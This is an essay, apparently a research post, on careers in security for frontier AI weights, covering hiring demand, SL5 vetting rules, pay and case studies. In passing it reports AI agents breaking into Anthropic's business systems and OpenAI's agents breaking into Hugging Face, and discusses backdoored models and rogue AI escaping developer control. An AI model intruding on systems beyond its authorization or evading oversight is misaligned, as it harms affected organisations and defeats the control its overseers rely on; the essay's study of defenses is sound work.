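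Published commitments were consistent with this when Nevo wrote, though a company may do more than it promises. Google DeepMind's plan for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties called for SL2, which is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. According to Coefficient Giving's guide, security teams at AI companies are trying to raise security without slowing development, which is roughly what one would expect given the incentives. Companies will fund measures that protect weights and barely inconvenience researchers, but an isolated network that slows every experiment will meet resistance.

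A developer loses customers if sabotage makes its model noticeably worse, but not if the model has a dormant backdoor like the one in Nevo's wartime example. Chaver thinks people outside the AI safety community are very unlikely to work on defenses against rogue AI, which seems too pessimistic for some of the work. Any business that lets AI agents handle its files and payments wants to limit what they can do, so there are paying customers for agent permissions and sandboxes, though few, if any, for plans to deal with a model that deliberately escapes its developer's control.

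Startups are in a similar position. Chaver is enthusiastic about them because they have to persuade someone to adopt their product, but warns of a large gap between what the market now wants and SL5. A startup can help close that gap where each small improvement is worth buying on its own, but it can't do much where the protection is useful only once the whole system is in place.

### The intrusion at Anthropic

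An intrusion in the fall of 2026 showed how ordinary security failures can matter for weight theft, sabotage and rogue deployment. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, tested Anthropic's defenses through its bug bounty program. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, human researchers tried for a few days without success, and then Cathedral's AI agents got in in less than 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software.

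The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer information, and Slack messages. Some of those messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia's summary of reporting by The Washington Post. Anthropic confirmed that the intruders had accessed a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said they did not reach source code or model weights. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

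Keeping track of suppliers' software and limiting what it can reach is routine work at any large company. A failure at a retailer might expose salaries and customer records, but at an AI developer the same records could show a foreign intelligence service who works on the most valuable models, who is unhappy with their pay and what a convincing internal message looks like. That would make bribery easier. In an older example of the supplier problem, given by Ladish, Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure companies on the project and using them to reach others.

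The weights remained out of reach, which suggests that Anthropic had separated them from its business systems. This is not strong evidence that they would have been safe from an attack by a state, because Cathedral lost access quickly and said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. A state would have had no reason to hold back and might have spent months looking for a way from the business systems to the weights.

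Both companies have an interest in how people interpret the episode. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the US government, and TechRadar notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security consequences and breaking the bounty program's rules. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI startup Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He described connections to outside applications as an acute problem for the whole industry, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

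An engineer who fixes such connections at an AI developer does some catastrophic-risk security, even if her job title and daily tasks would be the same at a bank. The relevant field is therefore larger than Chaver's estimate. Suppose the leading AI companies together employ 400 security staff, and a fifth of their effort makes state theft or sabotage harder. That would be 80 full-time equivalents, about twice the 30 to 45 that Chaver's table implies. Both the 400 and the fifth are rough guesses.

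The evidence doesn't allow an estimate much more precise than 40 to 200 full-time equivalents. The lower part of that range applies to someone designing SL5 systems or preparing for rogue deployments, because few of the companies' ordinary security staff do that work. For an AppSec engineer at an AI developer, the upper part is more appropriate.

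## Finding out why these jobs stay hard to fill

A field of 40 to 200 full-time equivalents could be small because employers can't afford to hire more people or because they can't find suitable ones. If they can't find suitable people, what the candidates lack also matters. An employer who needs ten years of security experience would get little help from a beginner who cares a great deal about AI risk, but might get a lot from an experienced engineer who has never thought about it.

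### Open Philanthropy's search

The best-documented failure to hire began in February 2018, when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) started looking for a full-time security expert to help the organizations it funds. This person would judge which defenses were feasible and how well they would deter attackers, help grantees put them in place, and bring more experts into the field. In June 2019, staff members Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser reported in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* that they had found nobody. Their post concerns global catastrophic risks (GCRs) from both AI and biology.

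Open Philanthropy's job was hard to fill partly because candidates had attractive alternatives. Senior security people repeatedly told Zabel and Muehlhauser that it was a seller's market. A talented expert could often choose among jobs that paid six or seven figures and came with a large team and interesting problems. Open Philanthropy's job offered less prestige and would probably do less for a later career in security. It also didn't match a familiar title such as chief information security officer, which made it riskier to accept.

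Open Philanthropy also knew too little about the security field to attract candidates easily or judge them well. A bad hire could do harm, because the new expert would probably see sensitive information and learn where systems were weak. Grantees might also feel obliged to work with the expert despite doubts, because they depend on their funder. Higher pay might have made up for the lack of prestige, but it wouldn't have helped Open Philanthropy tell whether a convincing candidate was actually good.

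One reader replied that hiring security consultants had been no harder than hiring usually is, and guessed that $200 an hour or more would buy help with encrypting servers on Amazon's cloud. The authors answered that the few consultants they had tried hadn't met their needs, and that they wanted someone closer to a "security officer", who could work out how a state might attack, design partly custom defenses, and learn how much inconvenience staff would tolerate. They had also struggled to find experts who readily adapted to these less common threats.

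This search was for one unusual job, so it is weak evidence about the supply of security staff in general. Zabel and Muehlhauser don't give the salary or the number of people who turned down the job, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difficulty was due to pay.

An employer in this position can split the job and pay an outside firm to do the routine part. Open Philanthropy's *Wavefront Security Cybersecurity Services* describes a grant of $206,464 to provide subsidized security services to nonprofits. But somebody still has to decide which threats each nonprofit should guard against, and the funder has kept looking for security staff. A reader's list of openings in *AMA: Six Open Philanthropy staffers discuss OP's new GCR hiring round* includes a "Security Associate / Lead" for biosecurity. More recently, Coefficient Giving advertised for an AI information security grantmaker at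 $151,800 to $189,000, according to a copy on the job site Jobera. These are different jobs, so the listings don't show that the original one stayed empty.

### Scoring the ten-year forecast

Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that in 2019 roles focused on global catastrophic risks, mostly in AI, had demand for about 3 to 15 security experts. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 in ten years. They also called it at least "plausible" that demand would exceed 75, if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated. The forecast runs until 2029, but most of it can already be scored.

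Demand has almost certainly passed 25. Chaver's count came to 40 to 60 full-time equivalents, excluding unfilled posts. Some of those people are policy researchers, not security experts, but the count also left out much of the work inside AI companies.

Whether demand has passed 75 depends on which jobs count. Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) found 683 postings with an information security tag on the 80,000 Hours job board in the three years to March 2026. If each was for a separate job, only 11% would have to be for experienced people working on catastrophic risks for demand to reach 75. About 115 of the 683 were at Anthropic. The SL5 Task Force has also grown, from around 40 people in May 2025, according to Thiergart, to 100 in its technical track ten months later, most of whom had other jobs.

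However, running Anthropic's bug bounty isn't clearly a role focused on catastrophic risk. If only people who design SL5 systems or prepare for rogue deployments count, demand could still be below 75. The forecast of more than 25 therefore came true well ahead of time. The forecast of more than 75 is probably right on a broad definition, although "plausible" is too vague to score strictly. If anything, the forecasts were too cautious.

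They were also right about a related question. When a reader asked why some people advised against this career, one author recalled that the main worry was how few such roles there might be, and guessed that there would be fewer than in AI policy. Zurek counted 683 postings in security and 890 in policy. But the authors also predicted a continuing shortage of people, and the number of jobs can't show whether that prediction was right.

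### What employers lack in 2026

Careers advice now puts more weight on experience. 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a 2026 career review, says that most people will find it much easier to learn what they need to know about AI than to build enough skill in security. That knowledge is mostly conceptual, and people can teach it to themselves or learn it on the job. Security takes years of practice at looking for ways a system could fail. As an example of what the field has lacked, the review says that much early research on controlling untrusted AI systems missed useful ideas from sandboxing, an established security technique.

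According to the review, the field is short of people everywhere, but most of all in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. It also needs people with the rare combination of deep security experience and a real understanding of machine learning. An AppSec engineer from a bank would have the general habits of mind but probably not those specialties. The review gives no numbers for any of this. Its acknowledgements credit Chaver and Bloomfield with helping, so its agreement with Chaver about what the field needs is not independent confirmation.

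Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which reviews roughly three years of published writing on hiring, found very few programs that develop talent for AI security. By contrast, Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The field therefore has many promising junior researchers and not enough senior people to guide them.

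Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, explains that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Once an organization's senior researchers reach that limit, it hires only people who can work with little help, even if it has money to hire more. Teichman and Zurek write mainly about research, but the same probably happens in security, since 80,000 Hours describes far more junior than senior talent there and warns that new staff may get little management or feedback.

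Job advertisements may understate the demand for senior people. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that employers often tell 80,000 Hours they would love to hire people with many years or decades of experience, but that they may not advertise these roles. In Zurek's data, only 6% of leadership postings had a security tag, compared with 18.7% of all postings. This could mean few organizations want a head of security, or that they look for one through private contacts.

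Not all the evidence points to a shortage of security experts. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey of people who run leading AI safety organizations. They said the hardest profiles to find were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. They didn't name security experts. Several also said that one to three years in a relevant skill, plus a short course or fellowship on AI, could be enough for roles outside technical research.

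The most likely explanation is that few of these organizations were hiring for security. On the 80,000 Hours board, the security tag was far more common in AI companies' postings than in other employers'. If that explanation is right, the shortage is mainly at AI companies and a handful of specialist groups, and not every AI safety nonprofit urgently needs a security engineer.

### Motive or experience

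Zurek says organizations hiring senior operations staff usually want someone both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find committed juniors or uncommitted seniors. Security employers probably face a similar choice, and a rough calculation suggests they should usually hire the senior candidate.

Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of candidates, that 40% of the value of a weight-security job depends on choices nobody specifies or checks, and that someone without the safety motive achieves half as much on that part. A senior engineer without the motive then delivers 80% of the full value. If a motivated beginner delivers 30% in the first year and takes up a tenth of a senior colleague's time, the net is 20%, so the senior engineer is worth four times as much. Even a senior engineer who achieved nothing on the unspecified part would deliver 60%, three times as much as the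 beginner.

The beginner improves with time and might be the better choice for a program that will run for twenty years. But the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029. AI tools may also widen the gap between junior and senior engineers. Some of Teichman's interviewees said that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later.

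A beginner has better prospects in subjects so new that nobody has a decade of experience. 80,000 Hours suggests that people early in their careers should quickly develop expertise in one narrow area, such as a particular method of verifying hardware or a technique for controlling untrusted AI. That seems sensible, but it only works if some employer needs that expertise.

The case for hiring senior engineers who lack the safety motive depends on whether they can learn to think about unfamiliar threats. Open Philanthropy's experience in 2019 suggests that many can't, or at least not readily. More recent evidence is more encouraging. The founder of Mileva Security Labs, an Australian AI security company, writes in *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* that professionals who take the company's course finish it alarmed about AI safety and wanting to do something. This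 is weak evidence, because the founder sells the course and the participants chose or agreed to study AI security. The founder also thinks the main barrier is incentives, since most security staff work on what their employers pay them to worry about.

The acknowledgments in the draft SL5 standard are somewhat stronger evidence. Thiergart and colleagues thank, among others, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency and a former security chief of Google Cloud. People who built their careers in conventional security will evidently give some time to the problem once someone explains it, though advising a task force is a much smaller commitment than changing jobs.

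One commenter on the 2019 post argued for putting effort into people already well advanced in security, because it may be harder to become good at security by choosing it as a career than it is with machine learning. The same commenter knew many security people who thought the concern about global catastrophic risks was mistaken. Some of them could still protect model weights well, because someone can believe that a foreign state would like to steal a model without believing that AI threatens humanity. They would find it harder to prepare for a rogue deployment that they considered science fiction.

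A safety-motivated engineer who already has the experience is therefore in a strong position, but how strong depends on who else would take the job. If a senior engineer without the motive would accept it, she adds only the missing 20% of the value, leaving aside differences in skill, but if nobody else would, she adds all of it. Her motive may therefore matter more for whether she takes the job than for how she does it. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected people who cared about catastrophic risks to find the work more attractive and mind its drawbacks less.

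Those drawbacks are much smaller at a frontier AI company in 2026 than they were at a funder in 2018. Anthropic advertises up to $485,000 for a senior AppSec engineer, and few people in the industry would consider the job obscure. Plenty of senior engineers would take it for the money and the interesting problems. A five-person nonprofit that wants someone to invent a new kind of tamper-proof packaging for chips still has much the same drawbacks that Open Philanthropy had.

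### Whether higher pay would help

Employers could try to attract experienced people by paying more. Google's higher bug bounties redirected skilled people quickly, but these people were freelancers choosing what to look at next, and changing jobs is much harder.

80,000 Hours says that pay at nonprofits and small companies can match other security roles, that frontier companies pay a lot, and that government pays less but accounts for only a small part of the field. If that is right, low pay isn't the main reason nonprofits struggle to fill ordinary posts. But matching an average security salary isn't enough to attract the best people. Coefficient Giving's grantmaking salary of $151,800 to $189,000 is about half the $300,000 to $405,000 that Anthropic advertised for its less senior AppSec post. The comparison is rough because grantmaking is different work, but some of the same people could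 do either job.

Offering one candidate more can also mean raising the pay of existing staff. Suppose a nonprofit has five security staff earning $180,000 each and would have to pay $300,000 to attract a sixth. If it then has to raise the other five to $300,000, the sixth hire costs it an extra $900,000 a year. A large AI company can afford this more easily, and many of its engineers already earn that much.

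Even when a company hires someone by offering more money, the field grows only if that person comes from outside it, for example from a bank, a cloud provider or an intelligence agency. Higher pay should attract some people from such employers, and it is probably the quickest way to bring more experience into AI companies. But it can't produce many more people with ten years of hardware security experience by 2029, and it doesn't help a manager who doesn't know how to judge them.

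An engineer considering such a post could ask what the employer has tried. A post that has been open for a year at $160,000 might fill within weeks at $300,000. In that case, the employer could replace her by paying more, which it has so far refused to do. If the employer has already offered $400,000 and turned down every applicant as untrustworthy or unable to work alone, she is much harder to replace.

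### Clearance, location and trust

Protecting weights against states also requires people the employer can trust, and the strictest proposals would rule out many otherwise qualified engineers. Thiergart and colleagues propose assigning every position in the organization one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) to SenL-5 (custody of the weights).

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Terms the employee accepts |
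|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and 2 | Detailed disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Standard confidentiality agreement, monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Same form, closer monitoring | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and with references | Notice of travel, two-person approval for critical actions |
| SenL-5 | Same interviews, intensive monitoring of the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the job |

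The disclosure form is modeled on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances. The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. An engineer who values her privacy, has a side business or wants to be free to join a competitor might prefer the bank.

The rules also increase the number of people a company needs. Systems connected to the protected network would have to be in hardened areas with no wireless devices and normally no windows. Only SenL-5 staff could enter without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Keeping one area in use around the clock would therefore take 336 staff hours a week, which is more than eight full-time jobs before allowing for vacation. Visitors, including staff at SenL-4, would each need a SenL-5 escort.

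Not all of those eight need to be outstanding engineers. The second person must be trustworthy and understand an action well enough to refuse it, which a capable engineer with a few years' experience could probably do. Companies that adopt rules like these will create some demand for less experienced people who can pass the vetting. They would be unwise to hire complete beginners, because someone who approves whatever a senior colleague proposes provides no protection against that colleague.

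It isn't clear that a private company can vet people well enough. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but leave open whether it would be enough against a determined state. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), a June 2026 presidential memorandum lists help with personnel vetting among the ways agencies may assist AI companies. Such help could also avoid a legal difficulty. In California, an employer that commissions certain background reports must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers and let them request a copy, which is awkward if the report says the candidate may be working for a foreign intelligence service.

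Nationality can disqualify engineers who are otherwise trustworthy. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department required a license before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Just Security reports that Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. Until the government lifted the order on June 30, a foreign engineer at the company could not have worked directly with the models she was supposed to protect. The government could restrict future models in the same way.

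Location narrows the pool further. 80,000 Hours says much of the most important work is in the United States, with the United Kingdom second, and that being able to get a clearance keeps important options open. Under the draft standard, anyone with access to the protected network would also have to work from an approved facility, which would rule out working from home.

A safety-motivated engineer has no obvious advantage in formal vetting, which looks at things like foreign ties and debts, but she may have one in informal vetting. Teichman's interviewees put the most trust in having worked with someone directly or in a strong recommendation from a colleague they knew. An engineer who is already part of the AI safety community can get such a recommendation more easily than a better engineer from a defense contractor. Informal vetting helps find people who can work alone, but it is a poor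 defense against spies, who can also make friends and attend conferences.

Vetting creates a security problem, because the files it produces can be stolen. Ladish, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, describes how Chinese state hackers stole 22 million US government personnel records, including the kind of information people disclose on the SF-86, such as debts, past relationships and foreign contacts. The hackers could even identify CIA officers posing as diplomats, because those officers' names were missing from the files. If an AI company collected similar files on the people who guard its weights, anyone who stole them would learn whom to approach and how to put pressure on them. The company would need good security engineers to protect those files too.

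## Judging whether a commercial security job leads to the scarcer work

Most people who could protect model weights learned security somewhere else, often at a large technology company or in government. An engineer may have good reason to take a commercial job that someone else would have done just as well, if it makes her more likely to do the scarcer work later. Even a small increase can be enough. In the earlier invented example, the retailer would lose 0.64 of a year's work without her, and the AI developer would lose the equivalent of 22.5 retailer-years (0.45 × 50). If a year at the retailer raises her chance of later spending a year in the developer's post by three percentage points, that increase is worth 0.03 × 22.5, or about 0.68 retailer-years, slightly more than the 0.64 she adds at the retailer.

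The three points have to be an increase, though, and an engineer whom the developer would hire today gains little by waiting. It is also easy to imagine an increase, because almost any security job can look like preparation. A commercial job might help later through skill, influence or money, but each of these can fail in a different way, and all of them take time that she may not have.

### Which skills transfer

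80,000 Hours considers six kinds of security experience especially valuable for AI: national security, hardware, cryptography, network security, red-teaming and threat modeling. An engineer can get most of these in a commercial job, though not in a typical one. The last column below is a judgment about how much of the experience she could use.

| Commercial experience | Use in the scarcer work | How much transfers |
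|---|---|---|
| Defending a cloud provider or defense contractor against state hackers | Designing and running systems at SL4 and SL5 | Nearly all |
| Cloud infrastructure, identities and permissions | Limiting which people, machines and AI agents can reach the weights | Most |
| Hardware security | Tamper detection, checking what a data center's chips are doing | Most |
| Detection and incident response | Noticing a patient intruder or a model acting outside its permissions | Most, if the attackers were skilled |
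| Routine web application testing | Securing internal tools and suppliers' software | Some |
| Compliance | Writing standards that an auditor can check | Little, unless she has drafted technical requirements |

Routine web testing teaches her to think like an attacker, which is useful anywhere. But Bloomfield warns that penetration testers see less of an organization's overall defenses and may never deal with the difficulties of putting a fix in place. Those at consultancies also have little choice of clients. Compliance work can become what Bloomfield calls security theater, where the company satisfies its auditors without becoming much harder to attack.

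Her next job doesn't have to be in security. *We need non-cybersecurity people too* argues that experienced technologists who aren't security specialists make an enormous difference, because they can build systems that are reliable and possible to secure. Two years of running cloud systems at scale could therefore prepare her better than two more years of web tests. People often move between technical specialties, so a poor first choice needn't be permanent.

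The employer's name is a weak guide to what an engineer would learn in the job. When a reader of *Information security careers for GCR reduction* whose company had at least ten security teams asked which industry jobs would be good preparation, the reply was that the better ones probably involve many kinds of problem, very capable attackers and inventing some new solutions. Ladish, commenting on the same post, looked for good technical mentors, real attacks to respond to, red-team experience and practice in getting non-security colleagues to adopt controls. A large company may not offer that practice, because its security specialists can leave the fixing to another team.

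These lists are informed guesses, and nobody seems to have tested them against how people's careers turned out. They all include working against skilled attackers. An AppSec engineer who spends the year closing tickets at a bank doesn't meet that criterion, even if she does the job very well.

AI is a newer reason that a commercial security job might not build an engineer's skills. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *How AI tools shape expertise in cybersecurity professionals* describes security expertise as intuition that people build through repeated work on difficult problems. If AI tools take over the routine work that used to build this intuition, an engineer could spend three years approving their output and learn much less than someone who did the same job in 2020. The long-term effect is still largely unknown. Before accepting an offer, an engineer could ask which investigations people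 on the team still do themselves.

### Where to train, and when to stop training

In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser thought the best training was probably on a top industry team, such as Google's security team, or "maybe" at a government agency such as the NSA or its British counterpart, GCHQ. They stressed that they had investigated the question very little.

Ladish agreed about the large companies but doubted that government was as good for beginners. Senior people in intelligence agencies probably learn a lot, but junior staff may have less choice of problems and worse mentors. A coauthor of the post replied that this was roughly why they had written "maybe", and that someone with a strong clearance might learn classified methods of repelling state hackers. Ladish pointed out that a defense contractor such as Raytheon can also provide a clearance, and pays much better. Ladish recommended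 startups only if they show strong signs of valuing security, and most don't show them.

The career of the founder of Mileva Security Labs, an Australian AI security company, fits Ladish's distinction. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, the founder recalls that national security circles already treated AI security as a serious strategic issue when many practitioners outside them had never heard of it. But the founder was an acting technical director at Australia's signals intelligence agency, and a junior analyst might have learned far less. Government experience can also count against an applicant. A public health worker commenting on *New talent is coming to AI safety* had heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid for the field. That objection is probably weaker in security, where employers want people who know how states attack.

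By 2026, the advice for experienced people had changed. 80,000 Hours tells them to start applying right away, without further training, and says they might get hired faster than they expect. It still recommends that beginners build expertise first. Bloomfield similarly advised people to spend their first few years wherever they will learn fastest, since small organizations often can't train them. The newer advice therefore mostly affects experienced engineers who don't yet feel ready, such as one with eight years' experience who plans to spend two more at Google before applying.

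80,000 Hours gives no figures for how quickly people get hired, but some evidence suggests it can take a long time. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field from technology, law, government and other areas. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven came to feel that continuing was unsustainable, while three won transition grants or paid fellowships. Most of them volunteered after reading the researchers' previous article, and the findings do not separate those who had succeeded from those still trying. Security applicants probably face less competition, but the strictest employers may take longer to vet them.

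The sensible compromise is to apply now and keep the commercial job until an offer arrives. Applying would take her some evenings. She might learn from a rejection what she lacks, or she might learn nothing, since many of the interviewees got little or no feedback. She could learn more by talking to someone who hires for these posts.

She can also try the work without quitting her job. *Heron AI Security Fellowship* describes a four-month remote program in which experienced security professionals work in small teams on securing very powerful AI. *AI Security Fellowship*, apparently another listing for the same program, describes it as part time. Heron, which specializes in information security careers, also advises people individually. Chaver refers people who have no specific job in mind to Coefficient Giving's transition funding. There don't seem to be published figures on how many Heron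 fellows later changed jobs. Even a high number would be hard to interpret, because people who join such a program are already more likely than most to change jobs.

### Influence inside a company

An engineer who has brought a company through two bad incidents can ask for things that a newcomer can't. At an AI developer, she might use that trust to win a cap on outgoing data that researchers had resisted. At a retailer, the same trust would mostly bring better protection for customer records, so influence there is useful only as practice. Bloomfield thinks communication can matter as much as technical understanding, because good security regularly means asking colleagues to accept extra hurdles. Ladish learned to get people to adopt good practices while running security at the startup Reserve.

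It is hard to say how often this works at AI developers. Chaver's two examples of successful adoption both began with outside research organizations. But companies rarely reveal which employee persuaded them to adopt a safeguard, so outsiders would seldom hear of a success that began with an employee.

Failed attempts to change a company from inside are more visible. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. They were not security engineers, but they had tried to get OpenAI to, among other things, preserve models' chains of thought (the written reasoning that lets people check what a model is doing) and give outside evaluators more access.

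The three safety researchers OpenAI fired seem to have had real influence. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR was to investigate. Korbak raised concerns that METR would get too little access. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry and put him on the team working with METR, though it isn't clear that his objections led to this. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the commentator Zvi quotes an observer who says the three played central roles in that investigation, in a petition to slow frontier AI development, and in work on a common standard for keeping models' reasoning visible.

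The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1, a news site reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for a leak and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with its inquiry, and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies being the source.

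OpenAI says its investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns. It says Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. In the statement reported by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said its work requires a high degree of trust but gave no further details.

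The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI had authorized him to discuss a proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI blamed the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says that nearly a year earlier she had asked OpenAI to remove this access, and that she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

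The public evidence doesn't settle whose account is right, but both should worry an engineer who hopes to change a company from inside. If OpenAI's account is correct, she could lose her job for using an unapproved channel, even with good intentions. If the researchers' account is correct, official permission to talk to outsiders may not protect her. The Free Press Journal notes that OpenAI had already fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak that he disputed.

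A security engineer has less room for dissent than a researcher in one respect, because her job gives her access to more secrets. She might even have to investigate colleagues whose concerns she shares. She would be prudent to get written permission for outside contacts, use only approved channels, and decide in advance which refusals would make her resign.

The three also feared that OpenAI would now withdraw from outside oversight, but so far it hasn't. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI announced a pilot program in November giving METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations access to experimental models, training data and source code, although the company can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. The researchers' efforts may have contributed, but so may the publicity over Hugging Face. Korbak's other worry, that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns,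 is much harder to check from outside.

Before counting on influence, an engineer can ask an employer to describe a protection it adopted even though doing so slowed research or delayed a product, and to say who proposed it. If nobody can think of an example, she should give little weight to the influence she might have there.

### Money

Donations are much less replaceable than the work that pays for them. If a security engineer turns down a commercial job, the next candidate will earn a similar salary but probably won't give much of it to reducing catastrophic risk. Bloomfield therefore thinks that earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate, can do a lot of good, though usually less than working for an organization that does particularly important work.

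The financial benefit of a commercial job is the amount an engineer donates beyond what she would have given in the scarcer job. Suppose she would earn $350,000 at a technology company and donate 20% ($70,000), or earn $180,000 at a nonprofit that works on weight security and donate 10% ($18,000). The commercial job then adds $52,000 a year in donations, less than a third of the nonprofit salary. Even if several donors together covered the whole salary, the nonprofit would still need someone able to do the job.

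Donating is therefore a poor substitute for the work of an engineer who could fill one of these posts herself, especially if the field is shorter of leaders than of funding. It may be the best option for a good web tester with no realistic prospect of such a post. But if a large funder would have paid for the same project, her donation frees that funder's money for something else, and the value of her donation depends on what that is.

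Saving might help her more than donating in the first few years. *New talent is coming to AI safety* points out that unpaid and badly paid entry work favors people with savings. With a year's expenses in the bank, she could accept a short contract or a lower salary when the right post appears. When this return fails, it is usually because her spending has risen with her pay until the nonprofit's $180,000 looks impossible to live on.

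### Delay and loss of motive

Suppose an engineer could start weight-security work now but would never reach more than half her potential, because nobody would train her properly. If she first spent two years in a demanding commercial job, she could work at her full potential. If the work stays useful for T years from today, starting now gives the equivalent of 0.5 × T years at full potential, and waiting gives T − 2 years. Waiting is better if T is more than four years.

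That assumes she is certain to move. Suppose instead that each year in the commercial job brings a 15% chance that she loses interest or settles in for good. Only about 72% of people like her would then move after two years, so the expected output from waiting falls to 0.72 × (T − 2), and waiting is better only if the work stays useful for more than about six and a half years. With a 5% annual chance, the threshold is about four and a half years. Both rates are invented, but they show that even a modest risk of never moving can outweigh a large gain in skill.

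Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years might put T at three or four, and she should start now if anyone will hire her. The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 is similarly close, and two years of training from December 2026 would leave her at most about one year to help meet it. If nobody will hire her yet, she gives up nothing by training, but she should choose the shortest training that would change an employer's mind.

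What she learns may also become outdated quickly. 80,000 Hours warns that work in AI security doesn't always stay useful for long. General skills should last longer than knowledge of one product, and Chaver expects people to be able to switch fairly easily between the neglected problems.

People can stay in commercial work without deciding to. In 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* argued that this path has limited personal downsides, because someone who doesn't find a high-impact job still has valuable skills. But those skills also make it comfortable to stay in a commercial job. An engineer might put off the move for another year because of a promotion, shares she would forfeit by leaving, or colleagues who never mention AI risk. Because of the 2019 post, one reader was about to begin a six-month rotation as a security engineer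 at Google. Someone later asked where that reader had ended up, but the question has no posted reply.

### Signs to check every year

Bloomfield advises people in government security to reassess regularly whether their work is making a meaningful difference, or is on a good path to it. The same habit makes sense in a commercial job. An engineer could put a date in her calendar and look for things that she has done, because intentions are too easy to renew. The job is probably still a route if most of these are true:

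- In the past year, she has applied for a post in catastrophic-risk security or asked someone who hires for one what she lacks. The answer is shorter than it was last year.
- She has spent at least a few months on work from the upper part of the skills table, preferably against capable attackers.
- If she is counting on influence, she can name a decision that her employer would have made differently without her. A friendly relationship with management doesn't count.
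- She has actually sent the donations she planned, or her savings would cover at least six months without pay.
- She has not postponed her original leaving date more than once, and a friend outside the company knows what it is.

A beginner can ignore the first sign for a year or two. An experienced engineer who fails most of them two years in a row should stop counting what the job might lead to as a reason to stay. She can still stay, but should then value the job only for the work she does there and the money she donates.

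## Putting the estimates together in three worked cases

One formula combines the steps so far:

net value = w × [q − (1 − a) × q′] + (1 − a) × d

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | How much a year of this work reduces catastrophic risk, with a year of ordinary commercial security work as 1 |
| q | Her output, as a fraction of what an experienced engineer produces in a year |
| q′ | The next candidate's output, on the same scale |
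| a | The added-job share |
| d | What the displaced candidate achieves outside the field, in commercial years |

An engineer who takes a job adds q to the field's output. On average, 1 − a other people end up outside the field because she entered it, and the field loses q′ for each of them. Multiplying the difference by w converts output into reduced risk, and the last term adds the value of anything useful those people do elsewhere.

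If w and q are 1 and d is zero, this reduces to the earlier expression p + (1 − p) × g, with a in place of p and 1 − q′ in place of g. She can still use p instead of a if she knows a lot about one post, but then d should also include the runner-up's work within the field, which a already accounts for.

w has to describe one more engineer, not the average one. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd points out that a new British doctor joins about 100,000 others, so the right figure is what doctor number 100,001 adds, which is probably far less than the average. In a very small organization, an extra person might even do more than the average, because staff can start to specialize.

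Every input below is an assumption. The values for a, q and q′ mostly come from the ranges in earlier sections, but w = 50 for weight security is the invented figure from the first example.

### A senior infrastructure-security engineer

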